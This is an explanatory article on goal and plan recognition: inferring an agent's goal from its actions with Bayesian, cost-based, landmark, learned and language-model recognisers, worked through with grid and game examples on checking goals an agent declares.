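# Goal and plan recognition as a check on the goals that agents declare

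## What goal recognition is and why a declared goal needs checking

Goal recognition means inferring an agent's goal from its actions. The agent can be a person, a robot, a company or a computer program. In a typical current definition, given in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), an observer has a set of candidate goals and a partial sequence of the agent's actions, and must rank the goals or assign each a probability. This is the reverse of planning, which starts from a goal and searches for actions that reach it. The field began in the late 1970s, and *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (2022) lists conversation systems, software assistants, computer games and tutoring programs among its applications.

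An agent can also say what its goal is. A true statement saves the observer a good deal of work. But an agent can sometimes benefit from a false one, so an observer who plans to act on the statement has reason to compare it with the agent's behavior.

### The basic terms

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, describe an ordinary case from driving. The driver of car A wants to cross several lanes in busy traffic. The driver of car B may be willing to make room, but only if A will move on rather than stay in B's lane.

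Here B's driver is the observer, or recogniser. The goal is the outcome A's driver wants, such as reaching the exit lane. The plan is the sequence of steps towards it: indicate, enter B's lane, keep going, enter the next lane. A's type is everything private about A's driver that shapes the driving, including the goal, skill, patience and appetite for risk. The declared goal is whatever A's driver conveys about the goal, perhaps with a wave that means "just passing through", although a driver who wants to take B's place in the queue can give the same wave.

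The review *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* distinguishes three related tasks by their output. Activity recognition takes raw sensor data, such as video or accelerometer readings, and labels what is happening at the moment, for example "car A is changing lanes". Goal recognition takes a series of such labels and returns the aim that best explains them, such as "A is heading for the exit". Plan recognition returns the aim together with the steps, including those still to come, such as "A will cross this lane, then the next, then slow down". Since plan recognition includes goal recognition and more, goal recognition alone is the better choice when the observer needs a fast answer and can do without the details.

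An action can be either a goal or a step in a larger plan. In the same review's example, "go to the bakery" is a goal to an observer watching someone leave the house, but a step to one asking why that person wants bread. Likewise, reaching the exit lane is A's goal on the motorway and one step in A's plan for getting home. An observer has to choose a level of description before the question "what is the goal?" has a single answer.

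Recognising an agent's goal also differs from predicting its behaviour. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) distinguishes plan recognition from type-based reasoning, which predicts what an agent will do in a given situation but not what the actions are for. If B models A as an impatient driver, B might predict quite well that A will dart into the first gap, but B could not tell from that model whether A means to stay there.

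### Unaware, helpful or misleading

How much an action reveals about an agent's goal depends on whether the agent cares what the observer concludes. The agent may be unaware of the observer or indifferent to it, it may want the observer to understand and choose actions that make its goal clear, or it may want the observer to infer the wrong goal.

The earliest work dealt with agents unaware of being observed. *The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978) presented BELIEVER, a system intended as a psychological theory of how people understand the actions of others. It covered one actor at a time, whose actions might succeed or fail, and explained those actions by inferring a goal and fitting them into a plan. *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (Perrault and Allen, 1980) remarked that this algorithm assumed no interaction between the agent making the inference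 and the agent whose goals were being inferred.

They needed that interaction because their subject was conversation. A customer asks a store clerk "Where are the steaks?" and the clerk replies "How many do you want?" The clerk has inferred a goal that the customer never stated. This could be ordinary observation, since the customer may have meant to fetch the steaks alone. But speakers know that hearers make such inferences and rely on them to do so. Someone who asks "Can you tell me the secret?" normally expects the hearer to work out that this is a request, and the hearer can work out that the speaker expected it. The observer then has a second source of evidence, which is what the speaker must have expected a listener to infer from the words.

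Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, credits Cohen, Perrault and Allen with two terms that are still used: "keyhole" recognition, in which the observer only watches, and "intended" recognition, in which the observer can assume that the agent is arranging its activities to make its intentions clear. Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1982), in *Beyond question answering*, wanted computer systems to respond to the goals behind a user's question as well as to the question itself.

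This early work on conversation mostly took honesty for granted. In *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* (1978), Perrault, Allen and Cohen considered only two agents cooperating on a single high-level goal. In their program, a speaker could inform a hearer only of something the speaker believed, and the hearer was convinced once they knew that the speaker believed it. They admitted that this trivialised convincing people. Under those rules, a declared goal is the speaker's actual goal. They also noted that lying requires three nested levels of belief, because a liar must believe one thing while believing that the other party believes that the liar believes the opposite.

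Hostile agents came into the research later. Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, wrote that previous work had assumed the agent was not actively resisting recognition. Their example is a computer intruder who hides some actions. The observer sees a break-in, then finds that the event logs are gone, and has to infer that the intruder also scanned the system beforehand and cleaned up afterwards. Theft and vandalism both fit these observations, and their program rated the two equally likely. The intruder hides actions but does not fake any. Geib and Goldman assumed that whatever the observer saw was true, but conceded that this assumption is open to question with hostile agents. An agent that acts out a false plan to mislead the observer poses a harder problem.

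As late as 2017, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* found that the vast majority of methods were for the keyhole case, in which the agent doesn't know it is being observed. These methods are an awkward fit for declared goals, because an agent that declares a goal knows it has an audience. They are still appropriate if the agent doesn't know that anyone is watching what it does next, but the observer can't assume this.

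### From actions to probabilities

Kautz's example shows why observers came to need probabilities. Suppose people only ever set out to hike, hunt, rob banks or cash cheques. Hunters and robbers both begin by getting a gun, and robbers and cheque-cashers both go to a bank. An observer who sees someone get a gun can conclude only that the person plans to hunt or rob a bank. If the same person then goes to a bank, robbery explains both actions with one plan, while the innocent explanation involves two, hunting and cashing a cheque. Under Kautz's theory, the observer chooses the explanation with the fewest plans unless other information rules it out, and so concludes that the person is robbing the bank.

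Most people would hesitate at that, because bank robbers are rare. The standard way to take such facts into account is Bayes' rule. In words: to find how probable a goal is after seeing some actions, take how probable it was before, multiply by how probable those actions would be if the agent had that goal, and divide by the total of the same product over all the candidate goals. Writing $G$ for a goal and $O$ for the observed actions,

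$$P(G \mid O) = \frac{P(O \mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'} P(O \mid G')\,P(G')}$$

$P(G)$ is the prior, $P(O \mid G)$ the likelihood and $P(G \mid O)$ the posterior.

Suppose, in Kautz's example, that of every 1,000 people in a town who get a gun, 999 are going hunting and one is going to rob a bank. Suppose also that one hunter in fifty stops at the bank on the way to cash a cheque. Then about 20 hunters and one robber arrive at the bank with a gun, so the probability that any one of them is the robber is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. The bank visit is strong evidence, since it raises the probability of robbery almost fiftyfold, but robbery was so unlikely to begin with that hunting is still by far the better guess.

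Kautz acknowledged that a major strength of the probabilistic approach is its ability to represent some plans as more likely than others from the start. Geib and Goldman credit the case for Bayesian inference in plan recognition to a 1993 paper by Charniak and Goldman. They add that the Bayesian method also favours the simpler explanation when the candidates are equally likely beforehand, so it keeps what was sensible in the older rule.

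If an observation is equally probable under every candidate goal, the likelihoods in the formula cancel and the posterior equals the prior, so the observer learns nothing about which goal the agent has. This applies to what an agent says, including the goal it declares, as well as to what it does.

### A game that turns on one belief

A small game from Dafoe and colleagues shows why getting a goal right matters. Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Column strictly prefers C and would also like Row to work on the same problem. Row is happy with either problem as long as Column works on it too. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

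| | Column works on C | Column works on D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row works on C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row works on D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column does better with C whatever Row does (1 rather than 0, or 0.5 rather than 0). If Row knows this, Row predicts C, also chooses C, and both get their best result. The game is a "one-sided assurance game" because only Row needs assurance about what the other player will choose.

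Suppose Row doesn't know Column's preferences and gives probability $p$ to Column working on C. Choosing C then brings Row, on average, $p - 0.1(1-p)$, which is $1.1p - 0.1$. Choosing D brings $1 - p$. C is the better choice when

$$1.1p - 0.1 > 1 - p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1.1}{2.1} \approx 0.52$$

The threshold depends on how much Row loses from each possible mistake. If Row wrongly expects C, Row gets −0.1 instead of 1, a loss of 1.1. If Row wrongly expects D, Row gets 0 instead of 1, a loss of 1. Row loses slightly more by trusting wrongly, so Row needs slightly better than even odds before trusting. If Row's estimate stops at 0.50, Row chooses D, so Row loses 1 and Column loses 0.5. They lose this only because Row lacked a correct belief about what Column wanted, since there was never any conflict between them.

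Cooperation can also fail when agents know each other's goals perfectly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, so both may defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Dafoe and colleagues treat this as a commitment problem, which better understanding does not solve.

### Why Row can't just ask, or just watch

In the game as it stands, Row could ask Column, who gains from answering honestly. A Column who preferred D and wanted company would also gain from saying so. Asking becomes unreliable in a mixed-motive setting, where interests partly agree and partly conflict. If Column might be a rival, who will work on D regardless and wants Row out of the way on C, then a rival and a genuine collaborator are equally likely to say "I'm going to work on C". The statement therefore doesn't change Row's probability that Column is a collaborator.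 If that probability began at 0.4, it stays at 0.4, Row chooses D, and a collaborator who told the truth gains nothing from it. Economists call messages cheap talk when they bind nobody and sending them has no direct effect on payoffs, and Dafoe and colleagues note that players may ignore such messages when incentives conflict. People can also declare the wrong goal without being dishonest, since they may lack adequate conscious access to their own preferences.

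So Row watches instead, and sees Column reading about problem C. Suppose 60% of collaborators would do that, and 50% of rivals, because the two problems share a literature. Row's probability that Column is a collaborator rises from 0.4 to 0.44, still below the 0.52 needed to choose C. If only 30% of rivals would do it, the probability would rise to 0.57, and Row would choose C. Starting from 0.4, Row needs to see an action more than 1.65 times as likely from a collaborator as from a rival, and may not see one before the choice is due. Driver B has the same problem on the motorway. A driver who is passing through and a driver who intends to stay both begin by entering B's lane, and B can't tell which is which until after making room.

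## Inferring a goal from the cost of plans

Row's estimate of Column rested on assumed likelihoods. A real observer commonly derives them from the cost of plans. Agents usually prefer low-cost plans for reaching their goals, so an action on a low-cost route to a goal is evidence for that goal, and an action that raises the cost of reaching it is evidence against it.

### The recognition problem

In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner (2010) define a recognition problem by a model of the world, a set of candidate goals, a sequence of observed actions, and a prior probability for each goal. The model contains the facts that can be true, those that are true at the start, and the available actions, each with its preconditions, effects and cost. The solution is a posterior probability for each goal. The observations may have gaps, so a plan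 agrees with them if it contains the observed actions in the same order, even if it also contains other actions.

Suppose an agent starts at the cell (0,0) of an open grid and can move one cell left, right, up or down at a cost of 1. The candidate goals are A at (10,0) and B at (0,10), each with a prior of one half. The observer next sees the agent at (3,1). (Here the observation is a place rather than an action, which is usual in navigation problems and makes no difference to the reasoning.)

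Ramírez and Geffner assume that actions always have their expected effects and that both agent and observer know the starting state. The agent's true goal must also be on the observer's list. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, so if the agent is heading somewhere other than A or B, the observer can still become nearly certain of one of them.

### Plan libraries

Earlier recognisers mostly searched a plan library, a stock of known plans for each goal, for the plan that best matched the observations. According to *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi and Pereira, 2021), much of this work treated recognition as parsing. The library defined which sequences of actions made up a valid plan, much as a grammar defines which sequences of words make up a sentence.

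A plan library is tedious to write, and *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* points out that an agent may use a plan the library doesn't contain. This is almost bound to happen in navigation, because the number of ways to get from one point in a city to another is potentially infinite, as Masters and Sardina (2019) note in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*.

Libraries also work poorly for agents that pursue several goals at once. A computer intruder might want to steal data from one server and vandalise another, and might use some of the same steps for both. It isn't clear in general how to combine a stored plan for the theft with one for the vandalism. A planner can take "data stolen from server 1 and server 2 vandalised" as a single goal and search for a plan. Ramírez and Geffner add that one can convert a library into a model of actions if its plans don't loop,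 but can't in general convert a model into a library.

### Two plans for each goal

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The paper's first method kept a goal on the list only if some optimal plan for it agreed with the observations. This works for an agent that always follows an optimal plan. On the grid, the lowest-cost route to A costs 10 and the lowest-cost route to A through (3,1) costs 12, so the method rules out A. It also rules out B, which leaves no goals on the list.

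The 2010 method ranks goals instead of eliminating them. For each goal $G$, the observer runs a planner to find the cheapest plan that agrees with the observations $O$, at cost $c(G,O)$. The observer then runs it again to find the cheapest plan that does *not* agree with them, at cost $c(G,\overline{O})$. A plan for this second run needs only to miss one of the observed actions or to put them in a different order. The cost difference is

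$$\Delta(G,O) = c(G,O) - c(G,\overline{O})$$

Ordinary planners have no option for requiring a plan to match observations, so Ramírez and Geffner build the requirement into the model. They add a marker fact for each observed action. Each marker becomes true only if its action happens after the previous marker has become true, so the last marker is true exactly when the whole sequence has occurred in order. Planning for G with the last marker true gives the first cost, and planning for G with it false gives the second.

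To get from costs to likelihoods, they assume that the probability of a course of action falls exponentially with its cost, at a rate set by a positive constant $\beta$. The ratio of $P(O \mid G)$ to $P(\overline{O} \mid G)$ is then $e^{-\beta\Delta}$. Since the agent either produces the observations or doesn't, the two probabilities add up to 1, and

$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{e^{-\beta\Delta(G,O)}}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta(G,O)}}$$

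Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying by the prior and normalising. The constant $\beta$ is often called a temperature parameter. A high $\beta$ means the observer expects the agent to stick to low-cost plans and treats small detours as strong evidence. As $\beta$ approaches zero, detours stop mattering and the posterior approaches the prior.

On the grid, a route to A through (3,1) costs 12 and the best route that misses (3,1) costs 10, so the cost difference for A is 2. For B the costs are 16 and 10, so the difference is 6. With $\beta = 1$ the likelihoods are about 0.119 for A and 0.0025 for B. Both are small because passing through (3,1) adds to the cost of reaching either goal, but the likelihood for B is much smaller because it adds more. With equal priors, the posterior for A is 0.98.

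Choosing the goal with the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations can give the wrong answer, as a case in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) shows. Suppose, for illustration, that the first goal has two plans, with costs of 5 and 9, and the second goal has one plan, with a cost of 10. The observations fit the plans with costs of 9 and 10. The lowest-cost fitting plan belongs to the first goal, but an agent with that goal would have had to pass up the plan with a cost of 5. An agent with the second goal would have done exactly what the observer saw. Comparing the cost of each goal's fitting plan with the alternatives for the same goal therefore identifies the second goal.

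The second planner run also distinguishes goals that a comparison with the plain optimal cost would rate equally. Suppose goals L, M and R all lie north of the agent, with M directly north, and the agent moves north. The move is on an optimal path to all three, so it doesn't raise the cost of reaching any of them. But without that move, an agent going to M would have needed a longer route, while an agent going to L or R could have started sideways and travelled no farther. The cost difference is therefore negative for M and zero for L and R, so M comes out as the most probable.

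This sensitivity to alternatives is limited, as Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge, because the method considers only the best plan that agrees with the observations and the best plan that does not. If a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one agrees with the observations, disagreement ought to be three times as likely as agreement, but their formula makes them equally likely. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, construct a grid in which one goal has two optimal paths and another has 3,003. Counting paths would make the first goal far more likely for an agent seen on an optimal path to both, but the formula rates the goals equally.

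### How well the method worked

Ramírez and Geffner tested the 2010 method on six domains with equal priors. In the slowest, an agent stacks six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, so each recognition problem requires 40 planner runs, two for each word. An optimal planner took 20 to 35 minutes per problem. It always put the true word in first place, but when only 10% of the actions were visible, an average of six words tied for first. A greedy planner, which stops at the first plan it finds, took 53 seconds but was much less reliable. It never put the true word in first place with 10% of the actions visible, and did so 73% of the time with all of them visible.

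The greedy planner did better in a computer-intrusion domain with an average of 15 candidate goals. There it took less than six seconds per problem and always ranked the true goal first or tied for first.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method under favourable conditions. They generated the observations by planning in the same model that the recogniser used, with optimal plans in four domains and suboptimal plans in the other two. The results therefore show how well the method recognises agents when its model has their costs right. If a person avoids a short cut because it is badly lit and the model omits that cost, the observer may read the detour as evidence of a different goal.

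### A cheaper formula

Running the planner twice per goal is manageable when the observer has all the evidence at once, but an observer who wants an up-to-date answer has to repeat the runs after every observation. With 5 goals and 20 observations, that takes 200 runs. The problem is worse for robots because planning a collision-free path that respects a robot's dynamics is slow. *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* (2023) reports that it can take many minutes for a single observation and a single goal. The paper instead computes a trajectory to each goal in advance and measures how far the agent is from each trajectory.

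Masters and Sardina found a more exact shortcut for navigation. They first use the cost of the best path of any kind in place of the cost of the best path that disagrees with the observations. The two costs are equal unless every optimal path passes through all the observed places, as in the case of M above. When Masters and Sardina reproduced that case, the original formula gave M a probability of 0.342 and the others 0.329 each, while the simplified one gave all three 0.333. No such case came up in their randomly generated tests.

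They then drop the path the agent has already walked. A route through the observed places consists of the stretch up to the agent's latest position $n$ and the stretch from there to the goal. The first stretch costs the same whatever the goal is, so it cannot affect which goal comes out ahead. With $s$ for the start, what remains is

$$\Delta'(g) = c(n,g) - c(s,g)$$

This is the remaining cost from where the agent is now minus the cost from where it started. A negative value means the agent has got closer to the goal.

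To turn the differences into probabilities, one can weight each goal by $e^{-\beta\Delta'}$, the plain exponential that *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) applies to a plan's extra length. On the grid this gives:

| | Goal A (10,0) | Goal B (0,10) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost from the start (0,0) | 10 | 10 |
| Remaining cost from (3,1) | 8 | 12 |
| Cost difference | −2 | +2 |
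| Weight at $\beta = 1$ | 7.39 | 0.14 |
| Posterior at $\beta = 1$ | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Posterior at $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.88 | 0.12 |

An observer who needs to be 90% sure before acting would act at $\beta = 1$ and wait at $\beta = 0.5$, on the same evidence. The right value depends on how consistently this agent chooses low-cost plans, which the observer has to know or estimate separately. If the agent were at (3,3), both differences would be zero and no value of $\beta$ would help the observer tell the goals apart.

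The probabilities also depend on how the differences are weighted. Masters and Sardina put their differences into Ramírez and Geffner's likelihood formula, which on this grid would give A only 0.88 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.73 at $\beta = 0.5$. The ranking stays the same, but the probabilities change because the formula depends on the absolute size of the differences, and leaving out the path already walked lowers both by 4. Masters and Sardina noticed this effect in their experiments and corrected it by adding a large constant to every difference. With the plain exponential, the shift cancels out, so no correction is needed.

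A formula from Vered, Kaminka and Biham (2016) divides the optimal cost by the cost through the observations instead of subtracting. A then scores 10/12 and B scores 10/16, which gives A a probability of only 0.57. All of these methods rank A above B, but the size of the gap depends on a modelling choice. An observer who plans to act when a probability passes a threshold should therefore first check, on agents whose goals are known, that goals rated at 90% are right about 90% of the time.

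Priors can matter just as much. If nine agents in ten on this grid go to B, the same observation gives A a probability of 0.86 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.45 when $\beta = 0.5$. In their survey, Meneguzzi and Pereira found that virtually all recognisers treat the candidate goals as equally likely beforehand, which they consider a potential opening for deception.

In Masters and Sardina's tests on maps of connected rooms, with agents taking suboptimal paths, the original formula took 14 to 35 seconds per problem and the fastest one took 2.4 to 3.2 seconds. If the entrances and possible destinations are fixed, an observer can do all the planning beforehand. In their example, airport security staff could work out in advance every spot at which a particular gate becomes the most likely destination, and then watch only those spots.

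The drawback is that the agent's history no longer counts. An agent that walked almost to B, turned round at (0,9) and then went to (3,1) gets the same 0.98 for A as one that came directly. The original formula does no better, giving 0.980 for the direct path and 0.982 for the wandering one. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) describes this fault, in which confidence in the leading goal can rise as behaviour becomes more erratic.

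### Landmarks

Some recognisers avoid generating plans during recognition altogether. A landmark is a step that every plan for a goal must contain, or in some versions a fact that must become true along the way. Nobody can post a letter without at some point having the letter in hand. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2017) built a recogniser on this idea. It extracts a set of landmarks $L(G)$ for each goal and, as the observations come in, scores each goal by the fraction of its landmarks that the agent has reached:

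$$\text{score}(G,O) = \frac{\text{landmarks of } G \text{ observed so far}}{\text{all landmarks of } G}$$

Finding every landmark can be as hard as planning, but the observer can compute a good approximation quickly and needs to do so only once per problem. After that, the observer recognizes goals by counting landmarks. The method also doesn't assume that the agent is efficient, since even a wasteful plan has to contain the necessary steps.

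On the open grid, the agent can go around any cell between the start and A, so the only landmark for A still ahead is A itself, and the two goals are tied at (3,1). If a wall with a single gate surrounds A, the gate is also a landmark. Once the agent passes through it, the agent has reached one of A's two landmarks and none of B's. The method therefore works better on tasks with many unavoidable steps than on open ground with many equivalent routes.

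*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* reports recent tests of this method on four planning domains. With 10% of the agent's actions visible, the true goal was among the method's top-scoring goals in 45% of problems. This rose to 69% with half of the actions visible and 99% with all of them. The method took about three seconds on average.

### Recognisers that learn from examples

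Both planning and landmarks require a model of the world, usually written by hand, and an error in the model becomes an error in the inference. A neural network can instead learn the connection between behaviour and goals from examples. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza, 2019) compared several networks with the cost-based methods on five artificial domains, including navigation, computer intrusion and cooking.

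For navigation they used maps from the computer game StarCraft, each with five possible destinations, and showed the recognisers the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a path. A network that took the map as an image was the most accurate, followed by Masters and Sardina's formula. The network trained in about 10 seconds and made each prediction in about 4 milliseconds. The formula took 7 seconds to prepare and about 10 microseconds per prediction, while Ramírez and Geffner's method took a second. In the other four domains, the networks took about a millisecond, while Ramírez and Geffner's method took minutes and sometimes hours. A simple network was also more accurate in almost every comparison.

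Maynard and colleagues had expected the cost-based methods to win, and their explanation for why those methods lost is plausible. The program that generated the paths tended to choose the same route to a given goal even when others were equally short. The networks learned these preferred routes, whereas a cost-based formula treats equally short routes as equally likely. They argue that this is a fair advantage because people have habitual routes too. That seems right for an observer who watches the same people in the same place every day, but not for one who meets a stranger. When they trained a network on many maps at once, its early predictions were right about 20% of the time, no better than random guessing among five destinations.

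*Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza, 2020), a later paper from the same group, tries to combine the two approaches. It calculates how much closer each step brings the agent to each goal, and gives a neural network the whole series. On the grid, suppose the agent reached (3,1) by taking three steps right and then one step up. The series for A is +1, +1, +1, −1, and for B it is −1, −1, −1, +1. The series for A adds up to 2, which is the cost difference from the faster formula with its sign reversed. The formula therefore gives every step the same weight, whereas a network can learn to give recent steps more weight, which helps if agents often change their minds or start off in an odd direction. Duhamel and colleagues found that the network was more accurate with these features than without them, and more accurate than a cost-based recogniser,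 on artificial maps and on video of pedestrians in a busy street.

Learned recognisers need examples in which somebody knows the agent's true goal. These were easy to get for the pedestrians, since the researchers could see where each person ended up. They would be harder to get for agents that might misstate their goals, because a network trained on those agents' stated goals would learn to predict their statements.

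### Language models as recognisers

A large language model can attempt goal recognition without a planner or a training set for the domain, because it has already learned a good deal about how people stack blocks and deliver packages. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, by Gusmão, Gavenski, Oren and Meneguzzi, tests whether that knowledge is enough. "Zero-shot" means that the models saw no worked examples. Each prompt contained a formal description of the domain, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions. The model had to give every goal a score, with the scores adding up to 1, then list the goals tied for the top score and explain its reasoning.

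The test used four domains. Blocks World has about 20 candidate goals per problem, and Campus, in which the observer infers a student's activity, has two. Driverlog, which involves drivers, trucks and packages, and Dock-Worker Robots, whose plans average 52 actions, each have about seven. There were 429 problems at each level of partial evidence and 163 in which the model was given the complete plan. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 (OpenAI's frontier model at the time) and two smaller open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B.

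Accuracy in the table below is the percentage of problems in which the true goal ranked first or tied for first. Precision also accounts for the number of tied goals, so a correct answer with four tied goals earns a quarter of the credit.

| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% of actions seen | Accuracy, 50% seen | Accuracy, all seen | Precision, 10% seen | Precision, all seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8 | 69.0 | 98.8 | 39.4 | 89.1 |
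| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 76.7 | 96.9 | 27.6 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 78.5 | 14.9 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 36.4 | 44.8 | 16.4 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 24.5 | 3.0 | 23.9 |

When evidence was scarce, GPT-OSS appeared much better than the landmark method mostly because it named more goals, an average of 4.9 against 1.3. The landmark method was more precise at that stage. With the whole plan visible, GPT-OSS was slightly less accurate than the landmark method but more precise. It took around two minutes per problem on the researchers' own hardware, while GPT-4o took about ten seconds through OpenAI's service. Qwen often returned nothing or an answer in the wrong format, so its scores are weak evidence of its ability to recognise goals.

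GPT-4o was the odd case because its accuracy was the same with a tenth of the evidence as with all of it. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on its prior expectations about the domain and did not update on new observations. On this account, it behaved like an observer whose posterior stays close to the prior whatever the agent does.

This is somewhat too harsh. In Blocks World, GPT-4o named 5.3 goals on average at the lowest level of evidence and was right 43.5% of the time. With the full plan, it named 2.0 goals and was right 41.3% of the time. Random lists of those lengths would have been right about 26% and 10% of the time, so GPT-4o must have gained some information from the extra actions. Its perfect accuracy on Campus, however, overstates its ability to recognize goals. With 10% of the actions visible, it named 1.9 of the two possible goals on average, so it usually named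 both.

Still, 41% is a poor result for an observer who has seen every action, since that observer can work out the final arrangement of the blocks and look for it in the list of goals. GPT-OSS did roughly this. Its explanations typically derived the state that the observed actions would produce and counted how many of each goal's facts were true in that state. GPT-4o's explanations often mentioned a relevant block that its scores did not reflect, or justified a score with a false claim. GPT-4o also tended to favour whichever goal came first in the list.

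The prompt may have contributed, because it made the models write their scores before their explanation, so a model that works things out by writing couldn't do so first. GPT-OSS produced between 6,800 and 11,200 tokens (word fragments) per answer on average, and GPT-4o about 900. Since the required answer was the same, most of the difference was probably reasoning that GPT-OSS did before it gave any scores. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 produced only about 1,200 tokens and still improved a good deal as the evidence grew. Gusmão and colleagues leave testing the reverse order for later work.

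The prompt also didn't include a warning that some actions might be missing from the sequence. Several models identified an observed action as impossible given the one before it. GPT-5.4 allowed for such gaps, and in one case it chose the right goal by working out what two of the three observed actions had jointly achieved. In another case GPT-OSS scored every goal equally, and in a third Qwen labeled the sequence impossible and stopped. A sentence in the prompt about missing actions might have prevented some of these failures.

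All four domains used ordinary names for objects and actions. In earlier studies of planning, language models performed far worse when researchers replaced such names with meaningless ones. Gusmão and colleagues have not yet tried this with recognition, so it is hard to tell how much of GPT-OSS's success came from following the actions and how much from knowing what people usually do with blocks and trucks.

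## What the observer knows about the agent beforehand

Knowing what people usually do with blocks and trucks helps an observer only when the agent behaves like those people. Recognisers that use a planner also depend on knowledge about the agent. In Ramírez and Geffner's method, the model specifies what the agent can do and what it knows at the start, $\beta$ specifies how well it plans, and the prior specifies which goals it tends to have. Together these settings describe a type of agent, and the quality of the inference depends on how accurate that description is.

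In *What's the Context?*, Masters and Vered identified 20 assumptions that recognisers of this kind make, often without stating them. By default, they assume that the agent has one goal, never changes it, and shares the observer's model of the world, including the costs of actions. The last assumption lets the observer infer the agent's goal from what it would itself be trying to achieve if it acted the same way. This fails for agents with costs of their own, such as a person who avoids a badly lit short cut.

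### Keeping several types in play

An observer who is unsure of the agent's type can list several and use the evidence to judge how probable each one is. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) treats a type as a program that takes the history of the interaction and returns a probability for each possible next action. An expert can write the types by hand, or a program can extract them from records of past behaviour. If each type includes a goal, the probability of a goal is the sum of the probabilities of the types that have it.

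Write $\theta$ for a type, $a_1, \dots, a_t$ for the actions so far and $H_k$ for the history before action $a_k$. The standard update is

$$P(\theta \mid a_1,\dots,a_t) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{k=1}^{t} P(a_k \mid H_k, \theta)$$

Suppose Row and Column play their research game once a day. Row considers two types of Column, each with a prior of 0.5. A collaborator works on problem C on 70% of days, and a rival does so on 10%. Row therefore estimates a 0.4 probability that Column will work on C on the first day. That is below the 0.52 Row needs to choose C, so Row works on D. Column then works on C, which a collaborator was seven times as likely as a rival to do. The probability that Column is a collaborator rises to 0.875, the estimate for the next day rises to 0.625, and Row switches to C.

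Row responds to the mixture of types, which can lead to a different choice than responding to the most probable type. If the probability of a collaborator were 0.6, Column would work on C with a probability of only 0.46, and Row should still choose D. The full method also plans several moves ahead and considers how much the reply to each move would reveal about the other agent's type, so it can favour an action partly because a collaborator and a rival would react to it differently.

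### When the beliefs become accurate

Albrecht and colleagues prove that an observer using this update will eventually predict the agent's behaviour correctly if the agent keeps the same type throughout, that type is on the list, and every type on the list has a prior above zero. The proof extends a result about repeated games in which every player learns about the others, from Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). Kalai and Lehrer require the players' beliefs to be compatible with the strategies actually in use. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* states this condition as a requirement that the players' beliefs give a positive probability to any event that can really happen. If the players also know their own payoffs and maximise expected utility, they end up in a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

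This guarantee is not enough for checking a declared goal, because an observer can predict everything the agent does and still not know its type. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of two types that both cooperate for as long as the observer does. If the observer defects, one type has a 10% chance of defecting forever and the other has a 50% chance. An observer who never defects will predict both types perfectly and learn nothing about which one it faces. An observer who defects and sees the agent defect forever in return still can't be certain, because either type could have done that.

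The condition that the type stays fixed matters too. Suppose one type always plays A, another always plays B, and a coin toss decides each round which of them the agent will be. Once the observer has seen both actions, each type is ruled out by the action it never plays, so both have probability zero and the formula breaks down. Adding the probabilities of the observed actions instead of multiplying them solves this case but causes trouble elsewhere. If the agent always plays A, and the list contains that type and one that picks A or B at random, adding gives the true type a probability that settles at two thirds, while multiplying would bring it close to certainty. Adding is reliable only when the types rarely choose the same action and seldom act at random.

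### When the true type is missing

Now suppose that Column is someone who works on C on 40% of days for reasons unrelated to collaboration or rivalry. Row's list doesn't include this type. The table shows what Row concludes if Column has worked on C on exactly 40% of the days so far.

| Days watched | Days on C | Probability of "collaborator" | Row's estimate that Column works on C next | Chance that a real collaborator works on C this seldom |
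|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | – |
| 10 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 4.7% |
| 20 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 20 | 0.997 | 0.70 | 0.001% |

Row's estimate happened to be right before there was any evidence, and it has become less accurate over fifty days of watching. Row now works on C every day and averages 0.34, but would average 0.60 by working on D. "Collaborator" has the highest posterior probability because a rival would have been even less likely to work on C so often. As Albrecht and colleagues put it, posterior beliefs measure the relative likelihood of types and "are no measure of truth".

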